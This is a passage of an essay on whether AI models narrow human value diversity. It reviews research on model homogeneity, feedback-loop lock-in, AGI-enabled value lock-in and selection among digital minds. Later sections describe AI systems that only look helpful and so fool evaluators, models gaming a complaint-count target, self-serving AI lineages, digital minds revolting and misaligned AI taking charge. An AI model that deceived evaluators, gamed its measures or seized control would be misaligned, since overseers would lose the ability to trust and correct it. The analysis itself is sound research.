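Other tasks give even lower counts. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were worth 1.6 independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on the measures that extreme items distort least, which makes the fifteen worth about 1.5 independent models. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent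 ratings on one benchmark. The software and repeated-rating figures count agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so they can make models look less independent than a comparison of errors would.

The invented correlation of 0.7 is therefore at the high end of what these studies found between different models, but even Kohli's 0.39 caps the effective number of independent sources at about 2.6. However, all of these studies used questions that have a right answer, unlike the question of whether to forgive a thief, and agreement on facts may be a poor guide to agreement on values.

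### Answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied requests with many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They had models answer 100 such requests 50 times each and compared the answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For the 25 models they discuss in most detail, average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

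These figures are less impressive with a suitable baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median was already 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither study compared the models with people. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

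Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers. He asked each model up to eight times to name a tree, a tool and a member of each of 94 other categories. For trees, 95 per cent of the answers were "oak", and for tools, 95 per cent were "hammer". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. In 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with human data, models' answers were more concentrated than people's. This is good evidence that models exaggerate what is already common.

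The result for the category closest to ethics is much less alarming. When Parikh asked for a virtue, the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23 per cent of responses. That made virtue one of the most varied categories, with an effective number of answers of at least four. But the virtue a model names puts very little constraint on its other answers, so two models can name different virtues and still give a council the same advice about thieves.

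### Whether models share values

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each option reflected a different value from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition and benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models answered, and Huang and colleagues counted how often each model chose each value. For every pair of models, these counts had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

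The contrast is real but probably exaggerated. A profile summarises thousands of choices, so two models could disagree about many individual dilemmas and still have nearly identical profiles. The people answered only about 107 questions each, and when a question came up twice they gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time, so their profiles contain much more noise. The models also agreed less on a standard questionnaire about values, where Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70. It would be a mistake to put 0.99 into the formula and conclude that ten models amount to one independent source of values.

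Other tests also find agreement, though weaker. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine providers compared pairs of morally relevant acts. Acts involving sanctity had the lowest average rating in all ten models, and those involving authority had the highest in eight. But the average gap was only 47 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means the higher-rated act would win about 57 per cent of comparisons. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) examined how ten models' priorities changed from abstract questions to concrete conflicts. On average, 7.8 of the ten moved in the same direction on a given value. If each had moved at random, an average of 6.2 would still have moved in the same direction.

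Why the models agree matters more to the argument than how closely they agree. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between the models' average choices and those of the 47 people. This suggests each model has learned roughly what people on average prefer. A model that learns from the writing of millions of people is a single source, but so is an opinion poll of a million people, and the poll's result depends on what those people think rather than on chance.

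In the first version of the thousand towns example, each adviser took its answer from one town at random, so forgiveness had a 51 per cent chance of being lost. Suppose instead that every adviser studies all thousand towns and recommends the most common policy. If more towns jail thieves than forgive them, forgiveness falls from a 20 per cent share to zero every time, which is the effect of strong conformity. The effective number of sources is one, but chance plays no part in the outcome.

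Under the revised definition, the winner's survival may still be arbitrary, because any other policy that had been equally common would have won instead. But if jail became common because it worked, earlier selection explains its success, and the advisers only completed that process.

AI models can also reflect a biased sample of human values. *Growth First, Care Second* cites concerns that models may poorly represent the cultural values of people whose languages have little text available for training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that leading models cluster at the most socially approved edge of human values rather than at the centre. On its measure, closed models deviate from the human baseline by 87 per cent on average, and models that anyone can download by 43 per cent. Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the models they studied rank values much as people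 do but express them with different strength.

Premise 3 is therefore better supported than the inference its defenders want to draw from it. Models do seem to provide few independent outlooks on everyday questions. But the more their similarity comes from learning what is common or socially approved, the less the surviving values depend on chance in a small sample.

### Whether people's own views converge

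Similar models will make people similar only if people adopt what the models offer. The clearest evidence concerns writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several controlled studies. Padmakumar and He found that essays by different people were less diverse when the writers used a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence when people used a model to generate ideas, although each person felt more productive.

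Having several AI developers may not preserve several independent sources of values. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews evidence that people's writing converges in style even when they use models from different companies. But similar style is only weak evidence of similar values, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* detected no such convergence in people's value priorities.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes how people's beliefs could converge over a longer period. In its formal model, one AI system and $N-1$ people estimate an unknown quantity, which the people keep measuring with random error. The system combines everyone's current beliefs, trusting each person's to a degree $\lambda_1$. Each person then combines the system's answer with their own measurements, trusting the answer to a degree $\lambda_2$. A value of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself.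 People treat the answer as independent evidence even though it already includes their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice.

We can follow the repeated evidence around the loop. Each of $N-1$ people passes a fraction $\lambda_1$ of their confidence to the system, which passes a fraction $\lambda_2$ of the total back to each of them. After one trip around the loop, old evidence comes back multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, the repeated evidence fades, new measurements correct early errors, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. But if

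$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

the repeated evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives. People then become more and more confident in an answer that never becomes exactly right. With 100 people, this happens as soon as both trust levels exceed 0.1.

The mechanism is amplification rather than drift, because nobody copies a role model chosen at random and extra people make the loop stronger. In one-to-many transmission, where $N_e = R$, extra learners make no difference. The theorem also concerns beliefs that can be true or false, and it shows that an error persists but doesn't show that the error is large. If a hundred people make independent errors, most of these cancel out when the system combines them, and the belief that takes over may be nearly correct, though a bias that everyone shares would remain. On a question of value, there may be no measurement to correct anyone, so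 a similar loop could strengthen whatever leaning the group started with.

The same paper tests the idea with 100 simulated people, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. They held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an authority, which read all their opinions and broadcast a combined view. Everyone then updated their opinions. Opinions became less varied on all four topics, and the groups ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, two opposing camps had become a single tight cluster after 200 rounds. This result held in eight runs. But a fair summary of a divided group should be near the middle, so the shift to an extreme probably comes from the way this model summarises or revises opinions. The simulation is weak evidence about people because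 one model played all the parts.

The evidence from real conversations comes from WildChat, a year of chat records from a site that gave 167,062 people access to ChatGPT. Researchers extracted concepts from about 740,000 conversations, arranged them in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts usually were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts in users' messages fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with the older GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant, but some results change with other measures of diversity.

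The evidence on model updates is more consistent. If the feedback loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three updates with data, though the result for one of them depends on the measure. Among the heaviest users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but significantly so on only two. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, which is fair, because people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, and they may ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics without holding fewer moral views.

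### What could keep the sources apart

Several developers let anyone download the weights of their models, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. A church or a city with enough hardware can retrain such a model to give different advice. Parikh's census, which scored models by how unexpected their answers were given the other models' answers, suggests that retraining makes a difference. Models that hobbyists or small companies had retrained, often to have a particular personality, gave answers on average about half as likely as those of the main American models. However, there were only six of these retrained models, and a distinctive model adds little to the effective number of sources if hardly anyone consults it.

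Competition between American and Chinese developers provides less variety than one might expect. Parikh found almost the same level of conformity in both groups, and Huang and colleagues found almost the same value profiles. But these findings come from tasks like naming trees and giving career advice, and Chinese rules matter more on political questions. Questions about Taiwan or citizens' duties to the state would probably separate the two groups much better, so there may be one source of values for private morality and two or more for politics.

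Users can also steer a model. When Huang and colleagues told four models which value to favour, the models chose the matching option, out of four, an average of 89 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 6.6 per cent when the models were told to act as a person who held that value. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a suitable prompt reliably makes answers more varied. So one model can serve towns with very different values, if they know what to ask for. For example, a council that already believes in forgiveness can ask for advice that reflects it. The model acts as a source of values when a council asks an open question and gets the default answer.

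Personalisation would adapt the default to each user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) compares shared and personal assistants in a formal model of writing and identifies conditions under which personal ones can preserve diversity across writers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* objects that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but by its own formula, lock-in is harder to reach with one person per assistant. The condition becomes $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, so at least one party must trust the other more than itself. If both trust levels are 0.5, the product is 0.25 for a personal assistant and 25 for an assistant that a hundred people share. Even if every user did become locked in, which would be bad for their beliefs, they would be locked into different ones, so variety between users would survive.

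Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that serve people with different values, instead of training every model towards one consensus. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in 2024. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever outlook the user asks for, or give each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The last of these shows that the number of developers need not matter. If one model advises all thousand towns and recommends forgiveness in a random 20 per cent of conversations, because 20 per cent of towns practised it, then each council makes its own draw from the full range of policies. $N_e$ is about a thousand, as it was when the councils copied one another.

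Current models are far from this. They repeat common answers and seldom give rare ones, which may be partly due to how developers train them. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer and found that reward models, which score answers during training, match human ratings less well where people's tastes differ. Another obstacle is that few councils would accept advice on criminal justice that depended on a random number. Councils would more readily accept the whole range of answers, but they would then have to choose among them using values they had learned elsewhere.

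### Values that people learn elsewhere

Most people still learn values from parents, friends, schools and religious communities, which are far more numerous than AI developers. Even a modest amount of such learning has a large effect on the effective number of sources. Suppose that in each round a fraction $f$ of the thousand towns takes its policy from AI and the rest copy a random town. Two towns can share an AI source only if both use AI, which has a probability of $f^2$. With the invented figures from before, the chance that two random towns share a role model is

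$$0.78\,f^2 + \frac{(1-f)^2}{1{,}000},$$

and $N_e$ is one divided by that.

| Share of towns that copy AI in each round | $N_e$ | Chance that a variant with a 5 per cent advantage wins from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 | 52% |
| 50% | 5 | 56% |
| 20% | 31 | 83% |
| 10% | 116 | 99.7% |

In this model, selection still works well if AI supplies a tenth of what towns learn about punishment, but a 5 per cent advantage makes very little difference if AI supplies half. Premise 3 is therefore as much a claim about people's reliance on AI for their values as about the number of developers, and the market figures don't measure that reliance.

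Measuring $f$ would be hard, because much of AI's influence could be indirect. A girl might say she learned her values from her grandmother, her priest and her teacher. But if the priest uses ChatGPT to prepare sermons and the teacher uses it to plan lessons, a survey that relied on her answer would underestimate $f$. The table also assumes that the towns outside AI's reach learn from one another at random. If half of them belong to one church and follow its teaching, that church is another large role model, and there were fewer than a thousand independent sources even before AI.

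## Whether AI would fix the surviving values or expose them to new selection

Even if a few AI models narrow the range of values in the thousand towns, people might later widen it again. Premise 4 denies this, holding that AI makes the outcome permanent. Such lock-in is in tension with the claim that values drift, because drift is a form of change. While policies on theft are still drifting, the one that wins this decade can lose in the next, but chance can no longer affect them once they stop changing. The argument therefore needs two stages, in which the range of values first narrows for arbitrary reasons and then becomes fixed.

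### The founder effect

Biologists call the first stage a founder effect. When a few birds colonise an island, they bring only some of the mainland population's genetic variants, and their descendants lack the rest no matter how numerous they become.

Suppose the thousand towns have a hundred different policies on theft, each used by ten towns, and five permanent advisers each take a policy from a random town. If the advisers are equally popular, the draw preserves 80 per cent of the diversity on average by the usual measure, as before, but at most five of the hundred policies survive. A founder effect can thus eliminate nearly all the rare values while preserving most of the measured diversity.

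The harm a freeze does depends on when it happens. Suppose two policies start with equal shares of the towns and one has a copying advantage of 5 per cent. An immediate freeze keeps the shares equal. Without a freeze, in a population large enough for chance not to matter, the favoured policy would have 62 per cent of the towns after ten rounds and 95 per cent after sixty, so an early freeze stops selection from spreading it. With an effective population size of five, almost no diversity remains after sixty rounds, and the favoured policy has won only 56 per cent of the time. An early freeze would at least have kept both policies.

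Drift alone can't supply the second stage. After one policy has replaced all the others, people can still invent alternatives. Under pure drift, the rate of replacement equals the innovation rate $\mu$, regardless of the number of towns. With one innovation per thousand acts of copying, the prevailing policy lasts about a thousand rounds on average. For a policy to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million rounds, $\mu$ would have to be about one in ten million. So for values to become permanent, something must almost stop people from inventing new ones, or stop new ones from spreading.

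### How AGI could preserve values

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, would make value lock-in possible. In value lock-in, a concept from the same paper, powerful actors become very unlikely ever to adopt a value from outside a much smaller set.

The smaller set can contain several values. If five developers each have a different outlook and will never admit a sixth, the available values are locked in, even if the towns' choices among them continue to drift.

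A written constitution can preserve values, but later readers have to guess how its drafters would have judged a new case. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind and ask it to judge the case. The mind could be an AI system designed for the purpose or a software emulation of a human brain. It could preserve almost any aim, such as democratic government, reverence for one religion, or doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

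Digital error correction can make the storage extremely reliable. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies of a file, each bit of each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and once a year the institution resets every bit to the majority value. A wrong bit survives only if at least four copies get it wrong in the same year, which has a probability of about

$$35 \times (10^{-6})^4 = 3.5 \times 10^{-23}.$$

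For a file of ten trillion bits, the chance of any lasting error in a million years is about 0.04 per cent. This assumes copies of the file fail independently, which is more plausible if they are far apart. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction would then eliminate them all.

The same technology also makes lost values easier to recover. An island population can't look up genes its founders didn't carry, but people could cheaply archive AI models that generate arguments for each of the hundred original policies. Values would then be harder to lose permanently, unless whoever holds power destroys the archive or refuses to consult it.

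An institution that stores a value also needs AI systems that act on it faithfully, and developers don't yet know how to guarantee that. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could learn how with enough time and effort. Human officials want status and survival as well as their institution's goals, whereas developers might design AI systems without such competing desires and test them in thousands of simulated emergencies. If developers never solve the problem but keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which wouldn't restore ordinary human politics either.

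AI systems' values might still change as they learn. People's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if the same is true of AI systems, new experience could shift their values. To guard against this, an institution could run an unaltered copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask what it would do. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss their answers. To cancel out random changes, it could have many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds vote.

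Voting is the least convincing of these safeguards because it removes only errors that the voters make independently. In the benchmark results described earlier, ten ratings from one model provided less information than two independent ratings would have. A thousand copies with the same blind spot could all vote for the same mistake.

Wei Dai raised a related problem in a comment on the proposal. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that seems twice as efficient. If the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, they will start producing something other than pleasure, even though every stored copy of the original aim is intact. Finnveden broadly agreed, but answered that a civilisation can make its reasoning more reliable by repeating it under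 different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it. Such reviews catch only mistakes that at least one reviewer doesn't share. A more drastic solution is to ban any philosophical inquiry that might change the institution's values, or to stop technological change. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would refuse such philosophical inquiry.

The institution must also survive its enemies. With uncontested military and economic power, it could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber any opponents, watch for weapons and rival institutions, and keep copies of everything it needs on several planets. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with the support of most of the world's powers could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation. They don't argue that anyone will build such an institution, and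 they point out that people who want democracy to last may need some of the same methods.

They also describe how values might stabilise without much deliberate effort. If technology has stopped changing, rulers no longer die, and AI systems are equally good at pursuing any goal, then no value has much competitive advantage over another. With the selection coefficient between values close to zero, whatever values people held at that point might persist.

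### MacAskill's mechanisms and his estimate

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds several mechanisms. Some give people more control over later values. Rulers have always died eventually, but one with an indefinite lifespan could stay in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. Successors have never fully shared their predecessors' values, but developers could choose the preferences of AI systems, and parents might one day choose those of their children. People might also alter their own minds, for example to make their religious faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could make such changes common.

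The remaining mechanisms reduce disruption. New inventions would stop upsetting the political order once people had invented nearly everything possible. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If defence becomes much easier than attack, many separate powers could each keep what they have indefinitely.

MacAskill thinks this last case could arise when people settle space. If nobody can take a star system from its owner, the first distribution could last. Star systems would go to whoever was powerful at the start if they were first come, first served, and to whoever was rich if they were auctioned. The owners' values would then last because of the owners' power or wealth, which is hitchhiking followed by lock-in. Values could still differ between owners, so lock-in doesn't have to produce uniformity, and people who fear both would need to say which they think is worse.

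His estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Let $V$ be how good the long-run future turns out to be and $C$ everything that happens by 2100. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid C)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[V \mid C]).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew how the century had gone. MacAskill puts it at about two-thirds of the total variance, a personal judgement for which he offers no calculation. The best possible forecast in 2100 would then have a correlation of about 0.58 with the eventual result. He attributes most of the one-third reduction in uncertainty to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover, so those causes would account for more than a sixth of the total variance. That is a great deal of influence for one century, but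 the claim is much weaker than premise 4, because most of the uncertainty about the future's value would remain.

He also argues that a short period of control could lead to a permanent one. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, seventeen of them add up to more than a million years. If a government has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control through each period, its chance of lasting through all seventeen is only 17 per cent. If the risk of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the chance is about 81 per cent. The argument therefore holds only if rulers become more secure over time, as well as planning further ahead. No ruler has had that kind of security so far, but AI-enforced institutions might provide it.

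### Hanson's reply

In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Hanson objected to an earlier version of this argument. He thought MacAskill had mixed up two ways values might stop changing. In the first, a single immortal power takes over the world and suppresses every deviation from its values. In the second, nobody takes over, but competition in a stable environment continues until the fittest values have won.

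If values stop changing because no rival can do better, the same values would probably have won from a different starting point. Premise 4 therefore holds only if an arbitrary starting point is preserved by something like a takeover, or at least by a world in which powers can no longer displace one another.

Hanson replied that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but people keep changing it, and it gradually stops working as the systems around it change.

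These examples show that something can last without staying the same. They are weaker evidence against Finnveden and colleagues, who accept that AI systems might change and propose specific ways to detect it. A firm's values change partly because new people join it, and a firm can't revive its founders to ask whether they approve. The comparison with software is a stronger objection, because an institution that has to deal with new situations can't leave its systems untouched.

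Hanson also doubted that any single power would get far enough ahead to impose its values everywhere. He thought this could happen only if a single AI system very quickly became far more capable than everyone else combined, which he considered unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies on less extreme assumptions. He argues that if progress keeps accelerating, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one, and that an easily defended balance of power could stabilise values even without a dominant country. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on how future technology turns out, and nobody has much evidence about that.

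MacAskill and Hanson disagree more sharply about preventing lock-in. In his book, MacAskill recommends a "long reflection", in which a civilisation safe from catastrophe could debate its values for centuries before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to keep any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law keeps a firm from dominating a market. He acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replied that a central power able to limit competition for that long could easily lock in values itself. He suspects many people would welcome this, because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in open competition.

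Hanson is surely right that this danger should be weighed. It is greatest with a single body that can stop change everywhere. It is much smaller with rules that only keep power divided, and such rules might prevent that kind of body from forming. Leaving competition alone also threatens variety. MacAskill expects that the ideologies with the most military power would then suppress the rest. Hanson grants that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator.

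### Digital minds in competition

Hanson forecasts that digital minds' values will face new selection, nearly the opposite of a freeze. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects wages to fall to subsistence because firms, if the law allows it, can copy a capable digital worker cheaply and much faster than the economy can grow. Once each worker earns barely enough to pay for its hardware and electricity, even a small distraction is dangerous. Suppose a mind's values lead it to spend a little time on unprofitable work, so its owners make 1 per cent fewer copies of it each month than of its rivals. Its numbers relative to theirs fall to 30 per cent of their starting level after ten years and to 0.2 per cent after fifty. Among five role models who renew their values once a generation, chance would far outweigh the same disadvantage.

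One reader of the post asked whether people could easily prevent poverty, war and especially disease in a virtual world. They might, and they could also limit copying by law, as Hanson's condition implies. That would weaken selection, so his forecast depends on how governments treat digital minds.

Hanson worries that people who fear misalignment may keep digital minds in something like slavery, with no chance to develop norms of their own. Humans and digital minds would then both keep drifting, at least until the digital minds revolted. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he therefore hopes for an attitude between love and fear, which would leave markets free to shape AI systems.

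Hanson thinks alignment could prolong drift, while Finnveden and colleagues think it could allow values to be frozen. The two views are compatible, because the effect depends on what developers align AI systems to. The values of systems aligned to whatever people currently believe will change with public opinion, while those of systems aligned to a stored, unchanging mind will stay the same. In both cases, competition among AI systems has little influence on their values while the alignment holds.

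### How long selection would take

Renewed selection could still be slow. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models competing AI lineages, which are families of systems that share weights and inherit the same behaviour. In each cycle of training and deployment, a system either helps humans and replicates less, or puts everything into replication. Occasional failures hit all the systems in a lineage at once. If people then restore the helpful systems first, selection can favour some helpfulness as insurance against these failures. The model covers only this disposition, not values in general.

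Suppose the favoured lineage grows at an average logarithmic rate of $I_1$ per cycle and its rival at $I_2$, and the favoured lineage starts at a fraction $z_0$ of the rival's size. The expected number of cycles before it catches up is at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/z_0)}{I_1 - I_2}.$$

For example, suppose people treat both kinds of system alike and helping uses 5 per cent of a system's resources. If shocks are rare, the purely self-serving lineage gains about 5.1 per cent on the helpful one per cycle. If it starts at a millionth of the helpful lineage's size, it needs about 270 cycles to catch up, or more than five human generations at fifty cycles each. If the two start at the same size, the helpful lineage falls to about 8 per cent of its rival's size within one generation. The speed of selection therefore depends heavily on how common the favoured disposition is at the start.

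In their simulations, Lo and Zhao first let human control select for helpful systems and then ended the control. Across three settings, the population took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to the mixture that selection favoured. At fifty cycles per human generation, that is 12 to 45 generations, or very roughly 300 to 1,100 years. Average helpfulness stayed at 87 per cent or higher during the first generation, although it was falling towards 48, 38 and 20 per cent in the three settings. A survey of AI behaviour 25 years after control ended would therefore have been misleadingly reassuring. Lo and Zhao chose the parameters for illustration, so the figures show only that selection among AI systems can take centuries even when the systems themselves change every few months.

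Selection also can't favour a disposition that no lineage has, so competition among AI systems wouldn't necessarily undo a founder effect. If all five founding models reject forgiveness, it will stay missing among their copies until somebody introduces it, however well a forgiving model would have competed.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection on fixed behaviour with two other processes. In the first, systems learn and pass on what they have learned. In the second, each system also generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. Unlike selection on fixed behaviour, neither process needs the best behaviour to exist at the start. When learning is effective enough, it speeds up adaptation, and testing variants speeds it up further. Testing more variants always helps, though the gain levels off for harder problems. In the most favourable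 case, the gain in speed grows roughly with $2\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 doubles it.

But if a system tests its variants against a mistaken target, more of this search leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. For example, if developers judge models that advise on theft by how few complaints the councils make, the models will become very good at avoiding complaints, whatever happens to thieves and victims. Selection on real results might correct this, but perhaps slowly. Meanwhile, whoever sets the tests has the influence that role models have in the earlier calculations. If only a few people set them, selection will be strong, but the standard it applies may be arbitrary.

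Tests can also favour systems that only look helpful. In an example from the coevolution paper, evaluators misjudge a tenth of systems, and those they judge self-serving replicate less. Genuinely helpful systems do best when the penalty is 30 per cent of replication, but at 90 per cent, systems that put effort into looking helpful do better, because genuine ones are sometimes penalised by mistake. Developers who saw only the test results might believe they had locked in a value when they had selected for an imitation of it.

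### Culture without human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that strong selection returns but no longer favours what is useful to people. Until now, every norm, story and ideology has needed people to carry it. The paper explains that this dependence kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare. Practices that helped their holders often spread because those holders did well. Harmful practices could spread too, but the worst tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed. The paper describes this as an imperfect guardrail.

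AI systems could remove it by creating and passing on culture themselves. Suppose a norm gains 6 per cent per round because it is persuasive and loses 8 per cent because it ruins the towns that adopt it. It declines by about 2 per cent per round. Now let a share $h$ of its carriers be AI systems that spread it just as well and suffer none of the harm. Its growth becomes

$$0.06 - 0.08(1 - h),$$

which is positive once $h$ exceeds a quarter. The norm can then spread although it is exactly as bad for people as before.

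AI could also speed up the process. A system that tests many versions of a message can find human weaknesses faster than people learn to resist them. Communities have slowly become more wary of spam and online radicalisation, but they may have much less time to adapt to what comes next.

The evidence so far is thin. The "Sydney" persona shows that a pattern can persist because models reproduce it easily, but the paper notes that the persona did little harm and that companies now usually modify their products to keep it from appearing. Companies were able to overrule selection deliberately because the persona was conspicuous and embarrassing, and a slight bias in moral advice would be harder to notice.

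Human moral traditions might flourish, and even multiply, while AI systems made most of the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* points to a similar case in Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever yet marginal within modern states. Value diversity could therefore be easy to misread, because the number of distinct values would grow even as most of them lost influence.

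### Telling the futures apart

A freeze, continued drift and renewed selection would affect variety differently, and each would leave different evidence.

| Future | Value diversity | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stays where it was, which could be high if many powers each keep their own values | New models match old ones, and popular new norms fail to enter them |
| Continued drift | Falls to the low level that innovation can sustain | Values change in no consistent direction, and separate markets move apart |
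| Renewed selection | Usually falls, though different conditions can favour different values | Separate markets move the same way, and a model's values predict its success |

None of these signs is conclusive. Separate markets might move together because people everywhere find the same arguments convincing, without any competition among AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that moral reflection leads everyone to the same goal. New models might match old ones because developers reuse the same data without trying to preserve anything.

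Concentration also makes drift and selection harder to tell apart. Suppose half of a population holds a value with a copying advantage of 5 per cent. Selection raises its share by about 1.25 percentage points per round on average. With an effective size of 1,000, the typical random change is 1.6 points, and six or seven observations are enough for the average effect of selection to reach twice its standard error. With an effective size of five, the typical random change is 22 points, and reaching the same threshold takes about 1,280 observations. A single value would reach fixation long before anyone could collect that many. Researchers would have to combine results from hundreds of values or markets, and those results won't be independent if a few models supply all of the values or markets.

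*The Lock-in Hypothesis* reports a fall in the diversity of moral concepts after ChatGPT updates, but this can't settle the question either, since diversity could fall at the start of any of the three futures. The paper defines lock-in as irreversible, and one year of conversations can't show irreversibility. It also suggests that diversity may have risen in some cases because people were making better use of versatile models, and it names fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data as forces against lock-in. A better test would track whether users and models took up concepts that had become rare when events made them relevant again. If they did, the values wouldn't be frozen.

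Today's models seem unlikely to fix values in place, because developers often replace them and revise the documents that guide them, and customers switch between companies. But this is weak evidence about later decades because, according to MacAskill, a government could start on the path to lock-in before the technology for permanent control exists.

The outcome also depends on whether lock-in or selection happens first. MacAskill thinks the technology for lock-in could arrive within decades, while selection takes centuries in Lo and Zhao's simulations. If both are right, lock-in would interrupt selection early and preserve something close to the founders' values. If digital minds compete as fiercely as Hanson expects, with new copies every month, selection could finish first, and the founders' values would last only if they helped their holders compete.

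## Whether selected values are better than chance survivors

If competition among digital minds runs its course before anyone can lock values in, the values that last will be those that helped their holders compete. Premise 5 implies that this would be better than values lasting by luck. Whether that is true depends on what we can learn about a value from its survival.

### What survival is evidence of

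Hanson's case for selection is that a norm that has survived centuries of war, famine and rivalry can at least sustain a society. Less is known about a norm that five advisers adopted last year. Suppose half of all new norms are harmless, and the other half give a town a 20 per cent chance of collapse in each generation. If a town has lasted ten generations, the chance that its norm is harmless rises from 50 per cent to about 90 per cent, because only 11 per cent of towns with harmful norms last that long.

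A town's long survival under a rule is useful evidence about that rule, but the evidence goes out of date. Ten generations of experience with a rule about inheriting farmland tell us little about how digital minds should share property. The evidence also covers only harm to the town itself, and a town that lives by raiding its neighbours may have lasted ten generations because of the raids.

In passages quoted on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill objects that higher fertility or faster growth doesn't make a society morally superior. He thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and through persuasion based on them.

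Growth could still favour good values by accident. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that people who care impartially about the future tend to save more, and may have more children. If their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and everyone else's by 2 per cent, their relative wealth increases about 130-fold in 500 years. But this process selects for patience. Someone who wants to build shrines to himself in as many galaxies as possible can be just as patient as an altruist, so growth could favour vanity as easily as altruism.

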